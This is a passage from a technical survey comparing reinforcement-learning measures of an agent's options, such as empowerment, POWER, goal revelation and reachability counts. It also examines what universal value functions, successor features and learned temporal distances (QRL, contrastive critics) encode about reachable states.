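potential empowerment of s ≤ log2(1 + D(s))

An agent's goal values give only an upper limit on a state's empowerment, so they can show that it is low but not that it is high. At a discount of 0.9, the limit is 1.89 bits for the hub, whose empowerment is 1.43 bits, and 2.78 bits for the forced corridor, whose empowerment is zero.

Comparing the state with two sure outcomes to the state with three blurred ones shows how much the result depends on the choice of measure. The figures below omit discounting, and the last two rows use the adaptation score with different variances.

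| Measure | Two sure outcomes | Three blurred outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability count | 2 | 3 |
| Sum of goal values | 2 | 2.3 |
| Individual power, ζ = 1 | 1 bit | 1.20 bits |
| Individual power, ζ = 2 | 1 bit | 0.82 bits |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.57 bits |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.667 | 0.663 |
| Adaptation, variance equal to number of outcomes | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Adaptation, variance of 1 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

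Changing ζ from 1 to 2 is enough to reverse the order, because squaring reduces the contribution of unreliable goals.

The exponent ζ also matters when a person makes mistakes. Heitzig and Potham consider someone who has k options and picks the intended one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With ζ = 2, individual power is highest at k = e^β − 1. For β = 3, that is about 19 options, and the person picks the intended one 53% of the time. With ζ = 1, each extra option still increases individual power a little. Empowerment is log2(k), which grows without limit because it doesn't depend on how well the person chooses.

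### Influence that serves no goal

Between individual power and empowerment, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues place a third quantity, *goal revelation*. A person has one of N goals, each equally likely, and an observer sees the path they take but not the goal. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and the path, so it measures how much the observer learns about what the person was trying to do. It can be at most log2(N). They prove a chain of inequalities:

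floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actual behaviour ≤ empowerment

The floor holds if no path can satisfy two goals. The observer can then guess whichever goal the path satisfied and be right at least as often as the person succeeds. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts that success rate into a minimum amount of information about the goal. With two goals and a 90% success rate, the path must carry at least 0.53 bits of this information, out of a possible 1. The next inequality holds because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions. The last holds because empowerment is a maximum over all ways of behaving, including the person's actual one. Empowerment here covers the whole path instead of only the final state.

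The chain puts the floor below empowerment. The floor rises with individual power but is lower than individual power. If the chain put individual power itself below empowerment, it would contradict the result for one-step worlds.

Empowerment can be high even when a person can't attain any goal. In one example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has three steps and wants to enter one of four rooms. A robot can either unlock the rooms or turn on a board of seven switches that none of the person's goals involve. With the board on, the person can flip one of the switches or wait at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible paths, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the rooms unlocked, the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three times, or never enter, which gives 13 paths, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would turn on the board and leave the rooms locked.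 The person then couldn't reach any goal, and goal revelation would be zero. If the robot unlocked the rooms instead, the person would be certain to succeed, and goal revelation would be 2 bits.

The plain reachability count would also favour the board if every arrangement of the switches counted as a separate state. A person at the board could then reach 63 other states within three steps, compared with four when the rooms are open. Individual power avoids this problem because its goals in the example are the four rooms. Empowerment can be restricted in a similar way. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* notes that including only part of the agent's sensor input focuses the measure on chosen aspects of the world. If the calculation covers only which room the person is in, the switch settings don't add to the person's empowerment.

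Goal revelation also has a counterexample. Suppose a person pursues one of two goals through an interface that works 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both goals. If the outcomes are swapped, so that pursuing one goal delivers the other, the observer can still work out the person's goal whenever the interface works. Revelation therefore stays at 0.9 bits, but the person's success rate falls from 90% to zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no quantity can guarantee that people attain their goals if it does not depend on which goal leads to which outcome.

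The same swap would make a learning agent's current policies fail at every goal, so their values would fall below the best possible values. The reachable set would stay the same, and the agent could recover by relearning its controls.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a floor on revelation for overlapping goals. Let P be the share of runs in which the agent attains the goal it is pursuing, and let K be the average number of goals that a run satisfies, intended or not. The chance that a run satisfies a goal picked at random from the N goals is then K/N. Revelation is at least the KL divergence between a yes/no outcome with probability P and one with probability K/N. In the forced corridor, every run satisfies every goal, so both probabilities are 1 and the floor is zero. At the hub, they are 1 and 1/3, and the floor is log2(3). This corrects the error in the count for the corridor without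 requiring the goals to be mutually exclusive. But computing the floor requires K, which the goal values V(s,g) don't provide.

### How often the measures agree

To compare the measures in environments not designed to separate them, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, a person has eight actions that lead to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome is a goal, and the person always takes the action most likely to achieve the current goal. With no discounting and ζ = 1, individual power is the logarithm of the summed goal values, and the floor ranks states in the same order as individual power.

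On average, individual power was 1.23 bits, empowerment 0.59, goal revelation 0.50 and the floor 0.27. Full revelation would have been 2.32 bits. Goal revelation fell short of that mostly because outcomes were partly random, which accounted for 1.69 bits. The other 0.14 bits were lost because different goals sometimes called for the same action.

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of states that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the simulations, it was 0.75 for empowerment and revelation, 0.62 for revelation and the floor, and 0.58 for empowerment and the floor. The last figure means that empowerment and the floor, which ranks states by the sum of goal values, put about 79% of pairs in the same order.

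The measures agreed less often on the single best state. Empowerment and revelation picked the same one in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip understates this agreement, since two unrelated measures would pick the same state out of 50 only 2% of the time. When the measures picked different states, their choices were often close in rank. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for revelation.

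As the paper points out, these environments make agreement easy because every outcome is relevant to the person's goals and no goals are swapped. Even so, agreement fell as the environments grew. Tau for empowerment and revelation was 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions but 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The simulations also cover only one step, so they leave out doorways, corridors and everything else that depends on distance, and they don't show how often a discounted count and empowerment would agree in a maze.

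### What a claim about optionality must specify

Because the measures can rank the same states differently, anyone who claims that an agent represents optionality has to specify which goals count, over what horizon and by which measure. For an agent trained to reach goals, its training suggests a choice for each.

The measure can use the goals the agent trained on, described in the same terms. An agent trained to enter rooms might have no reason to represent how many switch settings it can reach, so failing to find that number inside it would not be evidence about whether it represents how many rooms it can reach. The measure can also use the horizon set by the agent's training discount or the length of its runs. In the grid with the corner door, an agent trained at a discount of 0.5 could represent its short-range options well and still appear to fail if an experimenter looked for the empowerment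 values at 0.95.

The sum of the agent's own goal values fits the training most directly, because the agent learned to estimate those values. POWER and empowerment also depend on other facts, such as whether the agent can stay in a state it reaches. An experimenter who finds that a network's features predict one measure must also check the others, preferably in states that the measures rank differently. In the random environments, a network that encoded only empowerment would still have ranked about four-fifths of state pairs the same way as the summed goal values.

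## What do universal value functions and successor features store about a state?

An experimenter can query an agent's value for each goal and add up the results. Whether the agent also encodes this sum depends partly on how its network is built. Some networks give each state a vector (a list of numbers) that doesn't depend on the goal, and the average value across goals is then a weighted sum of those numbers. Other networks store how often the agent will visit each state if it follows a given policy. Those visits add up to the same total from every starting state, so the total doesn't indicate how many states the agent can reach.

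### A vector for each state and each goal

Schaul and colleagues start from a table like the one for the five-square maze, with a row for each state the agent has seen and a column for each goal. Many cells may be empty, because the agent has not tried every goal from every state. They look for a short vector x(s) for each state and a short vector y(g) for each goal whose product matches the known values:

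V(s,g) ≈ x(s)·y(g) = x_1(s)y_1(g) + … + x_d(s)y_d(g)

This is a low-rank factorisation, and the length d of the vectors is its rank. The vectors also fill in the empty cells, since any state vector can be multiplied by any goal vector. To handle states and goals that are not in the table, Schaul and colleagues train one network to produce the state vector from a description of the state, and another to produce the goal vector from a description of the goal. In a maze of two rooms with deadly lava blocks, this two-stage method learned about ten times faster than training on the values directly.

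Their first experiments used correct values, so they tested only how well the approximator generalises. They scored policies from 0 for random moves to 1 for optimal ones. In a grid of four rooms, the score reached the optimal level at a low rank, while the error in the values kept falling as the rank increased. An agent can therefore move well with vectors too short to reproduce its values accurately. But a count that sums values over many goals can accumulate errors that never change the agent's next move.

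The approximator handled new goals better when they lay among familiar ones. Trained on half of the goals in a one-room lava maze, with vectors of length 7, it gave useful values for the other half. When it trained only on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, its policies for goals in the fourth room scored 24%, give or take 8 points.

Schaul and colleagues then replaced the correct values with learned ones. In the video game *Ms. Pacman*, they treated 150 pellets as goals and trained a separate value function for each. An approximator built from 29 of these value functions produced value maps for five other pellets that were similar to the separately trained ones. They also trained an approximator directly from experience in a two-room maze. It generalised well after training on about a quarter of the possible state-goal pairs, although its policies remained suboptimal.

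### Reading the average off the state vector

If the factorisation is exact, the average value over n goals is

(1/n) × the sum over g of V(s,g) = x(s)·ȳ

where ȳ is the average of the goal vectors. The weights in ȳ are the same for every state, so the average goal value is a linear read-out of the state vector. If some goals are more common than others, a weighted average of the goal vectors gives the corresponding read-out. When every state is a goal and each state has a value of 1 for itself, n times the average is 1 + D(s), the discounted reachability count plus one.

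These weights come from the network's own goal vectors, so the experimenter doesn't have to fit them. But that alone doesn't show that the state vector encodes the count. The five switches from the first section are also valid state vectors, and they encode only the agent's position. The matching goal vectors are the columns of the table. Their average contains the average value for each square, so the read-out is still exact.

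Short vectors rule this out, because they have no room for a separate switch for each state. The best approximation of a given rank keeps the table's largest factors, which a standard method called singular value decomposition finds in order of size. The largest, or leading, factor gives each state a score u(s) and each goal a weight v(g), which satisfy

σ u(s) = the sum over g of V(s,g) v(g)

σ v(g) = the sum over s of V(s,g) u(s)

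Here σ is the size of the factor. A state's score is therefore a weighted sum of its goal values. If the table has no negative values, the weights can be chosen so that none is negative, by the Perron–Frobenius theorem. One way to find them is to start with equal weights, which makes the scores proportional to the row sums. The next step is to recalculate each goal's weight from how well the high-scoring states can reach it, then update the scores with the new weights, and repeat until both settle.

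Take a one-way chain in which the agent can go from A to B and from B to C but never back. At a discount of 0.9, the values are:

| From | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Row mean | Leading factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

The last column is scaled so that A gets 1. Both columns rank A first and C last, but B and C are closer to A in the leading factor. Goals A, B and C are weighted 1 : 1.75 : 2.06. Goal C has about twice the weight of goal A because the agent can reach C from every state. If a network could keep only this factor, the best linear read-out would estimate the row means as 0.82, 0.70 and 0.40.

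The leading factor matches the row sums more closely in the five-square maze with the ledge. The leading factor is 0.92, 0.98 and 1 for the squares above the ledge and 0.48 for both squares below it. The row sums, scaled in the same way, are 0.93, 0.98 and 1 above the ledge and 0.43 for both squares below it.

Schaul and colleagues may have found such a factor without looking for it. When they approximated the values in the four-room grid with three factors, the first appeared to separate the insides of rooms from the corners, and the other two together identified the room. The algebra predicts such a split between insides and corners, since squares in the middle are closer to most goals. But they judged what the factors represented from pictures and did not compare the first factor with the average goal value. The agent can also reach every square in this grid from every other, so the factor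 could reflect how central a square is but not how many squares the agent can reach from it.

*A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result about networks that have d features per state and must fit many value functions, each as a different weighted sum of those features. If the d largest factors of the value functions are unique, the features with the lowest average squared error span them, so each of these factors is a weighted sum of the features. For a table of goal values, a linear read-out can therefore recover the leading factor from any optimal set of features.

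The same result limits the error in estimating the average goal value from such features. With n states and n equally common goals, the best linear read-out has a root-mean-square error of at most σ_(d+1)/n, where σ_(d+1) is the size of the largest factor left out. For the chain with one feature, this limit is 0.28 and the actual error is 0.07. The result applies to the best possible features, which training may not find.

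### Where the algebra stops working

The leading factor can rank states wrongly when parts of the environment are cut off from each other. Suppose one area has four squares, each one step from the other three, and a pit that the agent can enter from any of them but never leave. A separate area has three squares, each one step from the other two. The leading factor is positive for the pit but zero throughout the smaller area, because its weights cover only goals in the larger area. The average goal value ranks them correctly, with 0.35 for each square in the smaller area and 0.125 for the pit. A second factor covers the smaller area, so a network needs at least two features to avoid this mistake.

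The network also need not store the average or the leading factor in a single unit. Suppose we replace the first two entries of every state vector with their sum and difference, and the first two entries of every goal vector with half their sum and half their difference. Every dot product of a state vector and a goal vector stays the same, but what the first entry represented is now spread over two entries. An experimenter who checks units one by one could therefore miss a quantity that a linear read-out recovers exactly.

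The number of goals whose value is above a threshold generally can't be read out linearly from a state's vector. Suppose an agent at X can only go to exit 1, an agent at Y can only go to exit 2, and an agent at Z goes to each exit with probability ½. Without discounting, the values for the two exits are (1, 0) from X, (0, 1) from Y and (½, ½) from Z. In a factorisation of rank 2, the vector for Z is halfway between the vectors for X and Y. Any linear read-out that returns 1 for both X and Y must also return 1 for Z, but two exits have values above zero from Z. Longer vectors could hold the correct count in an extra entry, but fitting the values doesn't require one.

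Learned values can also blur the threshold. *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (2024) extends the method to agents that choose among longer sequences of actions, and reports that a rank of 50 was enough to reproduce the correct table accurately. The network's values changed more gradually from state to state than the correct ones, which helped the agent over long distances. But this smoothness could cause counting errors at a ledge, where the correct values drop to zero within one step.

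Most later agents don't have a separate vector for each state. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) uses a network that takes the state and goal together as input and estimates the value of each action. The network learns by *bootstrapping*, updating each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. According to *Bilinear value networks* (2022), most algorithms for many goals use a single undivided network of this kind. Its units can respond to any mixture of state and goal, so their activity at a given state may change whenever the goal does. An experimenter can still average the outputs over all goals, but the network doesn't necessarily represent that average internally.

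*Bilinear value networks* argues that the original factorisation can represent only linear relationships between states and goals. It proposes instead multiplying a vector for the state and action by a second vector that depends on both the state and the goal. This fits more functions, but averaging the second vector over goals now gives different weights in each state, so no single linear read-out works for all states.

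Estimating a value for each action causes a similar problem even when the goal vectors are fixed. A given action's value, averaged over goals, is still a linear read-out of that action's vector. But different goals can require different actions, so averaging the best action's value for each goal does not give a linear read-out.

The two-vector design is still in use. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) presents it as the standard form of a universal value function, with a learned function that combines the two vectors. Contrastive critics, which learn to distinguish states the agent later reached from random ones, also often compare two vectors. The algebra above applies only if the combining function is a plain product. When Schaul and colleagues trained directly from experience, they used γ raised to the distance between the vectors,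 whose average over goals is not linear in the state vector.

### One policy always adds up to the same total

Goal values describe how well the agent can reach each state if it tries. The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, describes where the agent will go if it follows one policy π:

Ψ^π(s,s′) = E_π[the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γ^t × 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t, and 0 otherwise]

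Ψ^π(s,s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when starting from s and following policy π. Multiplying it by 1 − γ gives the normalised occupancy used earlier. If each state s′ gives a reward R(s′), the value of π at s is the sum over s′ of Ψ^π(s,s′)R(s′). When the rewards change, an agent that has learned Ψ^π can compute the policy's new value without learning again.

The discounted visits add up to the same total from every state. The agent is in exactly one state at each step, so the total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). At a discount of 0.9, this is 10. In a pit, all 10 visits are to the pit. At the hub with three absorbing exits, an agent that picks an exit at random makes one visit to the hub and, on average, three discounted visits to each exit. The total is again 10, even though the agent has three options at the hub and none in the pit.

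*Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) uses the successor representation to quantify reachability, with a uniformly random policy as one example. This makes sense for a single pair of states, because if the random policy tries every available action, Ψ(s,s′) is above zero exactly when s′ is reachable from s. The number of non-zero entries in the row for s is then the number of reachable states, including s itself. However, this number can't be worked out from the sum of the row.

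Row sums can differ between states if runs end. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado, 2025) treats terminal states as having no successors. If a run will end two steps from now, the row sum at a discount of 0.9 is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, instead of the 10 it would be if the run never ended. The row sum then measures how long the agent will keep going, which may be related to how many states it can reach but doesn't count them.

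*SR-Reward* (2025) describes a variant that counts only the first visit to each state. The variant's row sums also differ, since they give the discounted number of distinct states the policy will visit. The sum is 6.86 for the forced corridor, including the start, and 1.9 for the hub, whichever exit the agent takes. As with the reachability count, the corridor scores higher even though it offers no choice.

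The leading factor can also fail to distinguish between states when there is only one policy. If each move under the policy is as likely as the reverse move, Ψ is symmetric and all its rows and columns have the same sum, so its leading factor can be the same for every state. The argument from non-negative values still holds, because a weighted sum of visits can be constant. Goal values avoid this problem because each column of their table comes from a different policy.

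In *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, Lyle and Rowland (2021) show how a network can learn such factors. They analyse a network that learns the values of many random reward functions under one policy. As the number of reward functions grows, the factors of Ψ determine which features the network learns. But the proof assumes that the output weights stay frozen at their random starting values. When they let these weights learn in a four-room grid, one feature at first resembled a smooth pattern across the rooms but later became jagged, so the theorem is only a rough guide to what an ordinary agent stores.

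Averaging one policy's values over random reward functions also doesn't measure optionality. If every state has the same average reward, the policy's average value is that reward divided by 1 − γ, from every starting state. POWER instead averages the highest value that any policy can achieve under each reward function. With normally distributed rewards, this average is, up to scale, the Gaussian width of the set of state visits that different policies can produce.

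### Successor features for many policies

Successor features extend the successor representation to worlds with too many states to list. Each transition has a vector of features φ, such as whether the agent has picked up a ball or gone through a door, and the reward for a task is φ·w for some weights w. The successor features of a policy are the features it will meet, discounted and added up:

ψ^π(s,a) = E_π[the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γ^t φ_t, starting in s with action a]

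The value of the policy on any task is then ψ^π(s,a)·w. If there is one feature per state, ψ is essentially the successor representation, and its entries add up to a fixed total. The total need not be fixed with other features. If the features record objects collected, for example, the total is the discounted number of objects the policy will collect.

An agent that has learned successor features for several policies can combine those policies on a new task. It computes the value of each action under each policy, then takes the action with the highest value under any of them. This is called *generalised policy improvement*. If the successor features are exact, the agent does at least as well as each of the original policies from every state.

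An agent that relies on its stored policies can still miss good options. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) describes a traveller who arrives in a new city and knows the best café and the best restaurant. For a small penalty, she can explore and find five more places that serve both coffee and food. Suppose she has learned one policy for coffee and one for food. After exploring, either policy would still send her to the café or the restaurant, so exploring appears to bring only the penalty, and generalised policy improvement never chooses it. If she wants coffee and food equally, however, the best of the new places is worth 1 before the penalty, compared with 0.71 for the café or the restaurant.

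So the agent considers only the options that its stored policies use. To cover more policies, Borsa and colleagues train one network to estimate *universal successor features*, ψ(s,a,z), where z identifies a policy by the task it is best for. The value of policy z on task w is ψ(s,a,z)·w, and setting z equal to w gives a universal value function. In the city example, a network trained on randomly drawn values of z soon came close to the best possible result, although its only training tasks were coffee and food.

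They also tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons. Each type of object had its own feature, and each of the four training tasks rewarded one type. The agents then faced new combinations of rewards, some of them negative, with no further training. All the agents did well, and those with universal successor features did better than those with ordinary universal value functions. Choosing among the four training policies worked best at first, but when training covered a wider range of policies, using only the policy for the new task worked almost as well. These features describe the objects an agent will collect, so any measure of optionality computed from them would cover the objects it can collect rather than the places it can reach.

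Universal successor features with one feature per state contain information that goal values leave out. One example is Z, the sum over states of the highest occupancy any policy gives each one. Potential empowerment is at most log2(Z).

At the hub, the highest occupancies are 0.1 for the hub and 0.9 for each exit, so Z is 2.8. In the forced corridor, only one set of visits is possible, so Z is 1. The limit is therefore 1.49 bits for the hub and zero for the corridor. Their empowerment is 1.43 bits and zero, so these limits are much closer to it than the limits from goal values alone.

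Visits do better here because they depend on whether the agent can stay where it arrives. If it can wait in every state, Z is higher for the corridor (6.86) than for the hub (3.7), as POWER and empowerment were. But to compute Z, the experimenter has to add up the visits to each state under the policy that visits that state most, and training universal successor features doesn't require the network to compute this sum.

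Forward–backward representations make the sum even harder to read from a single vector. Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced them in 2021 as a way to prepare an agent for any reward function without choosing features by hand. One network produces a forward vector F(s,a,z) for each state, action and policy, and another produces a backward vector B(s′) for each future state. Training makes their product match the policy's visits:

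Ψ^z(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is the share of s′ in the training data. When the agent receives a reward function, it averages R(s′)B(s′) over the data to get z, and then takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z. If the match is exact, this is the best policy for that reward. Tse and colleagues list this ability to handle new rewards without further training among the uses of the successor representation.

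In a universal value function that multiplies a state vector by a goal vector, the dot product of the state vector and the average goal vector is the state's average value across goals. In an exact forward–backward representation, the dot product of the forward vector and the average backward vector is 1/(1 − γ) for every state, because it adds up one policy's discounted visits to all states. To get the values for many goals, the experimenter has to compute a new forward vector for each goal, using that goal's z. The values can be recovered from the network this way, but the algebra alone doesn't make any single vector contain their sum.

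Ordinary successor features also assume that the transitions stay the same. If someone locks a door, the stored visits include places that the agent can no longer reach. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) adds a second set of weights that describes the transitions. In a grid with unseen combinations of rewards and transitions, its agent's policy accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features. Versions of the network scored 86.8% when only the rewards varied during training and 91.3% when only the transitions varied.

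An agent can also apply features learned under one set of transitions to another set, but the calculation then uses the new transitions only for the first step. If a door three steps away is locked under the new transitions, the estimate still includes the states behind it. A count based on features could be correct only if the agent had features for the new transitions.

### Visits can look like options

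The fixed total holds only after the agent has finished learning. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling study the estimates during learning in *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (2018). These estimates usually start at zero and increase with each update, so a state's row sum depends on how often the agent has visited that state. Since visits can't be negative, this sum is also the row's ℓ1 norm, a standard measure of a vector's size.

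To analyse the effect, they define a variant that the agent could compute from its experience so far. If it has visited s n(s) times and moved from there to s′ n(s,s′) times, the variant sets the probability of that move to n(s,s′)/(n(s) + 1). The extra 1 acts like a move to nowhere, and it matters less as visits accumulate. Suppose the agent has visited every state n times. The row sum of the variant is then

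1/(1 − γn/(n + 1))

At a discount of 0.95, this is 1.9 after one visit, 7.3 after ten and 16.8 after a hundred, and it approaches 20.

Machado and colleagues prove that in the general case, where visit counts differ between states, the row sum lies between 1 + γ − γ/(n(s) + 1) and 1/(1 − γ) − γ/(n(s) + 1). Both bounds rise with n(s), but they are far apart at ordinary discounts. At γ = 0.95, the gap is about 18, while the term containing n(s) can change by at most 0.95. The theorem therefore allows a state with few visits to have a larger row sum than one with many, for example if its successors are much better explored.

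The experiments are stronger evidence. Machado and colleagues tracked the ordinary successor representation in RiverSwim, a chain of six states where a small reward is easy to get and a large one is hard to reach. Over 100 runs, the norm of each state's representation increased with the number of visits to that state. They then gave the agent a bonus equal to a constant divided by the norm, which rewards it for going to states it has visited less. The average return increased from about 25,000 to 1.2 million.

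A similar bonus worked in a larger network that learned the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen. The agent scored about 1,400 points on average with the bonus and about 400 without it, and both versions were also trained to predict the next image. More recently, *SR-Reward* uses the norm itself as a reward when the environment provides none, as a stand-in for visit counts. Tse and colleagues found that a related representation that also accounts for rewards along the way can guide exploration similarly.

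The number of visits to a state can confound a search for a reachability count inside an agent. A wandering agent passes through junctions more often than dead ends, and junctions also tend to have higher discounted reachability counts. A read-out fitted to partly learned successor features could therefore predict the reachability count well by using the number of visits. If the agent often gets stuck in a pit, the confound could work the other way, because the pit would have many visits but few reachable states.

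Goal values may have the same problem. If a network starts with values near zero and raises them through experience, it will underestimate what the agent can reach from unfamiliar states. The sum of its values would then be lower in those states, even if the agent can reach just as many goals from them.

Longer training reduces the confound in successor features because their totals converge, but the totals for rarely visited states may take a long time to do so. An experimenter can also record visits during training and check whether the read-out predicts the count among states visited equally often. A more direct test is to train two agents in the same maze, with one starting most of its runs in dead ends. Each state's reachability count is the same for both agents, so a read-out fitted to one should still work on the other if it recovers the count rather than the visits.

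## What do learned temporal distances capture about reachability?

Successor features describe where a policy will go. Many recent goal-reaching agents instead learn temporal distances, which describe how long it takes to get from one state to another. If the distances are exact, counting the goals at distance k or less gives the number of states the agent can reach within k steps. Learned distances can make this count wrong because some kinds cannot represent irreversible moves, some reflect the behaviour in the training data, and most give a finite distance to goals the agent can never reach.

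### Values as directed distances

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches its goal, with no discount. In a deterministic world, the best possible total reward is −d(s,g), where d(s,g) is the number of steps on the shortest route from s to g. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026) call d(s,g) the directed shortest-path distance in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability*. In the five-square maze with the ledge, d(3,4) is 1, but d(4,3) is infinite because the agent can never get from 4 to 3 and so receives −1 at every step forever.

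These distances form a quasimetric. They are never negative, the distance from a state to itself is 0, and they obey the triangle inequality

d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g)

for any waypoint w. The inequality holds because travelling through w is one way of getting to g, so the shortest route can't be longer. An ordinary metric must also have d(s,g) = d(g,s), but a quasimetric doesn't need to.

*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) also proves the converse, that every quasimetric is the negative optimal value function of some environment. With a single goal, by contrast, any function of the state can be an optimal value function. A network that can only output quasimetrics therefore rules out many wrong value functions without excluding any correct ones. This holds only for optimal values. A poor policy might take one step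 from square 1 to 2 and one step from 2 to 3, yet take ten steps from 1 to 3 when its goal is 3.

According to *Hierarchical Distance Decomposition for Minimum-Action-Distance Estimation* (2026), several earlier methods embedded states in a space where Euclidean distance represented travel time, and later work used quasimetrics to capture asymmetry. Euclidean distance is symmetric, so it gives the same number for both directions across the ledge. If that number is 1, the ledge seems climbable, and square 4 seems to have four reachable squares instead of one. If it is very large, the drop from 3 to 4 seems impossible. Any number in between is wrong in both directions.

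Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Gravity and momentum make many moves hard to reverse. Across nine goals, agents with a quasimetric averaged 86 and agents with a symmetric distance averaged 73, on a scale where 100 is the best possible. When the only goal was the top of the hill, both scored about 96. An agent can therefore do well at one goal even if its learned distances are wrong for the return journeys, but a count of reachable states depends on those distances too.

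### Pulling states apart

Wang and colleagues' method, quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), uses a simple objective:

maximise the average of d(s,g) over random pairs of states, subject to d(s,s′) ≤ 1 for every observed step from s to s′

They compare maximising d(s,g) to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The objects stop when the shortest chain is taut, so the distance between them is the length of that chain. Each link is an observed step, and the triangle inequality prevents d(s,g) from exceeding the length of any route made of these steps. Maximisation pushes d(s,g) up to the length of the shortest route. If the data cover all the steps and the optimisation is exact, d(s,g) equals the true distance.

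The network has two parts. An encoder turns each state into a vector, and a second part computes a directed distance from two vectors. One design for the second part, the Metric Residual Network, adds a directional term to a symmetric one:

d(x,y) = max over i of max(0, h_i(x) − h_i(y)) + ‖g(x) − g(y)‖

where h and g are learned features. For the five-square maze, let g be the square's number, and let h have a single entry that is 0 above the ledge and 50 below it. The distance from 3 to 4 is then 0 + 1 = 1, and the distance from 4 to 3 is 50 + 1 = 51. The entry h separates squares with four reachable neighbours from those with one, but it does so only by marking the side of the ledge. Finding it inside a network would not show that the network had counted anything.

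The 51 in this example should be infinite. No chain joins square 4 to square 3, so the objective keeps pushing them apart and has no maximum. Wang and colleagues define their distances as finite, and in practice they give less weight to distances that are already large, which makes training more stable. A trained network will therefore give unreachable goals a large distance that depends on the details of training. It will do the same for a goal that the agent could reach by a route missing from the data.

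QRL also assumes a deterministic world. Suppose a move works one time in ten and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Once the data contain a success, the constraint limits the distance to at most 1, although the agent needs ten attempts on average. When outcomes are random, a count based on these distances would include states that the agent reaches only by luck.

### Comparing futures

A *contrastive critic* learns from examples of what did and did not follow a state. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train it on recorded runs. For each state and action, they draw one later state from the same run, with nearer states more likely, and one state from the data at random. The critic learns to tell the two apart. Its score is the product of a vector for the state and action and a vector for the goal, and the best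 possible score is

f(s,a,g) = log [ p(g | s,a) / p(g) ]

Here p(g | s,a) is the discounted share of time that the recorded behaviour spends in g after action a in state s, and p(g) is how common g is among future states in the data overall. A score of log 2 means that g is twice as common after action a in s as it is overall. To reach a goal, the agent picks the action with the highest score for that goal.

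The critic learns from a mix of runs that aimed at different goals, so it estimates how likely the recorded behaviour is to end up at g. This can be far below the agent's chance of reaching g if it aimed for it. In the MountainCar test, the data came from random actions, and Wang and colleagues found that the critic's values mostly resembled those of a random policy. The values did not reflect boundaries between states with very different prospects under the best policy. The critic scored 54 on the nine goals, with large variation between runs.

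The score is not a distance either, since f(g,g) differs from state to state and is usually not zero. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, fix this by subtracting f(s,g) from f(g,g). The overall frequency p(g) cancels, which leaves the *successor distance*:

d_SD(s,g) = min over policies π of log [ p^π(g | g) / p^π(g | s) ]

They prove that it is a quasimetric even when actions have random results. It is infinite if no policy ever reaches g from s.

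The successor distance has a direct connection to the discounted reachability count. A policy that starts from s spends no time in g until it first arrives, after N steps, and from then on its future is the same as if it had started in g. So p^π(g | s) is p^π(g | g) multiplied by the average of γ^N, and

d_SD(s,g) = −log V(s,g)

where V(s,g) is the best average of γ^N, the same reachability score that Krakovna and colleagues use. Adding up e^(−d_SD) over all other states therefore gives the discounted reachability count exactly, with or without chance.

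For the move that works one time in ten, V is 0.47 at a discount of 0.9, the same as for a goal 7.1 certain steps away. If a move instead had a 90% chance of success and ended in a pit when it failed, the average number of steps would be infinite, but the successor distance would be equivalent to two certain steps.

These results concern the best policy for each goal. When the critic learns from one fixed behaviour, the sum of e^(−d_SD) is the discounted number of distinct other states that the behaviour will visit, as in the first-visit variant of the successor representation. This sum would be low at a crossroads where the recorded agent always turned left and soon stopped.

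Myers and colleagues train a quasimetric network on contrastive data, either directly or by first learning a critic and then copying its distances. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the data contained four kinds of one-way journeys, and many start and goal pairs never appeared on the same journey. Their agent reached about 80% of goals, while the best earlier method reached about 50%. The triangle inequality helps because it limits the distance between two states that the data never connect directly, as long as the data connect both to a common waypoint. In the largest maze of AntMaze, which a simulated four-legged robot must navigate, one version succeeded in 74.5% of runs with varied data, compared with 54.1% for the contrastive critic and 51.5% for QRL.

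### Longer journeys

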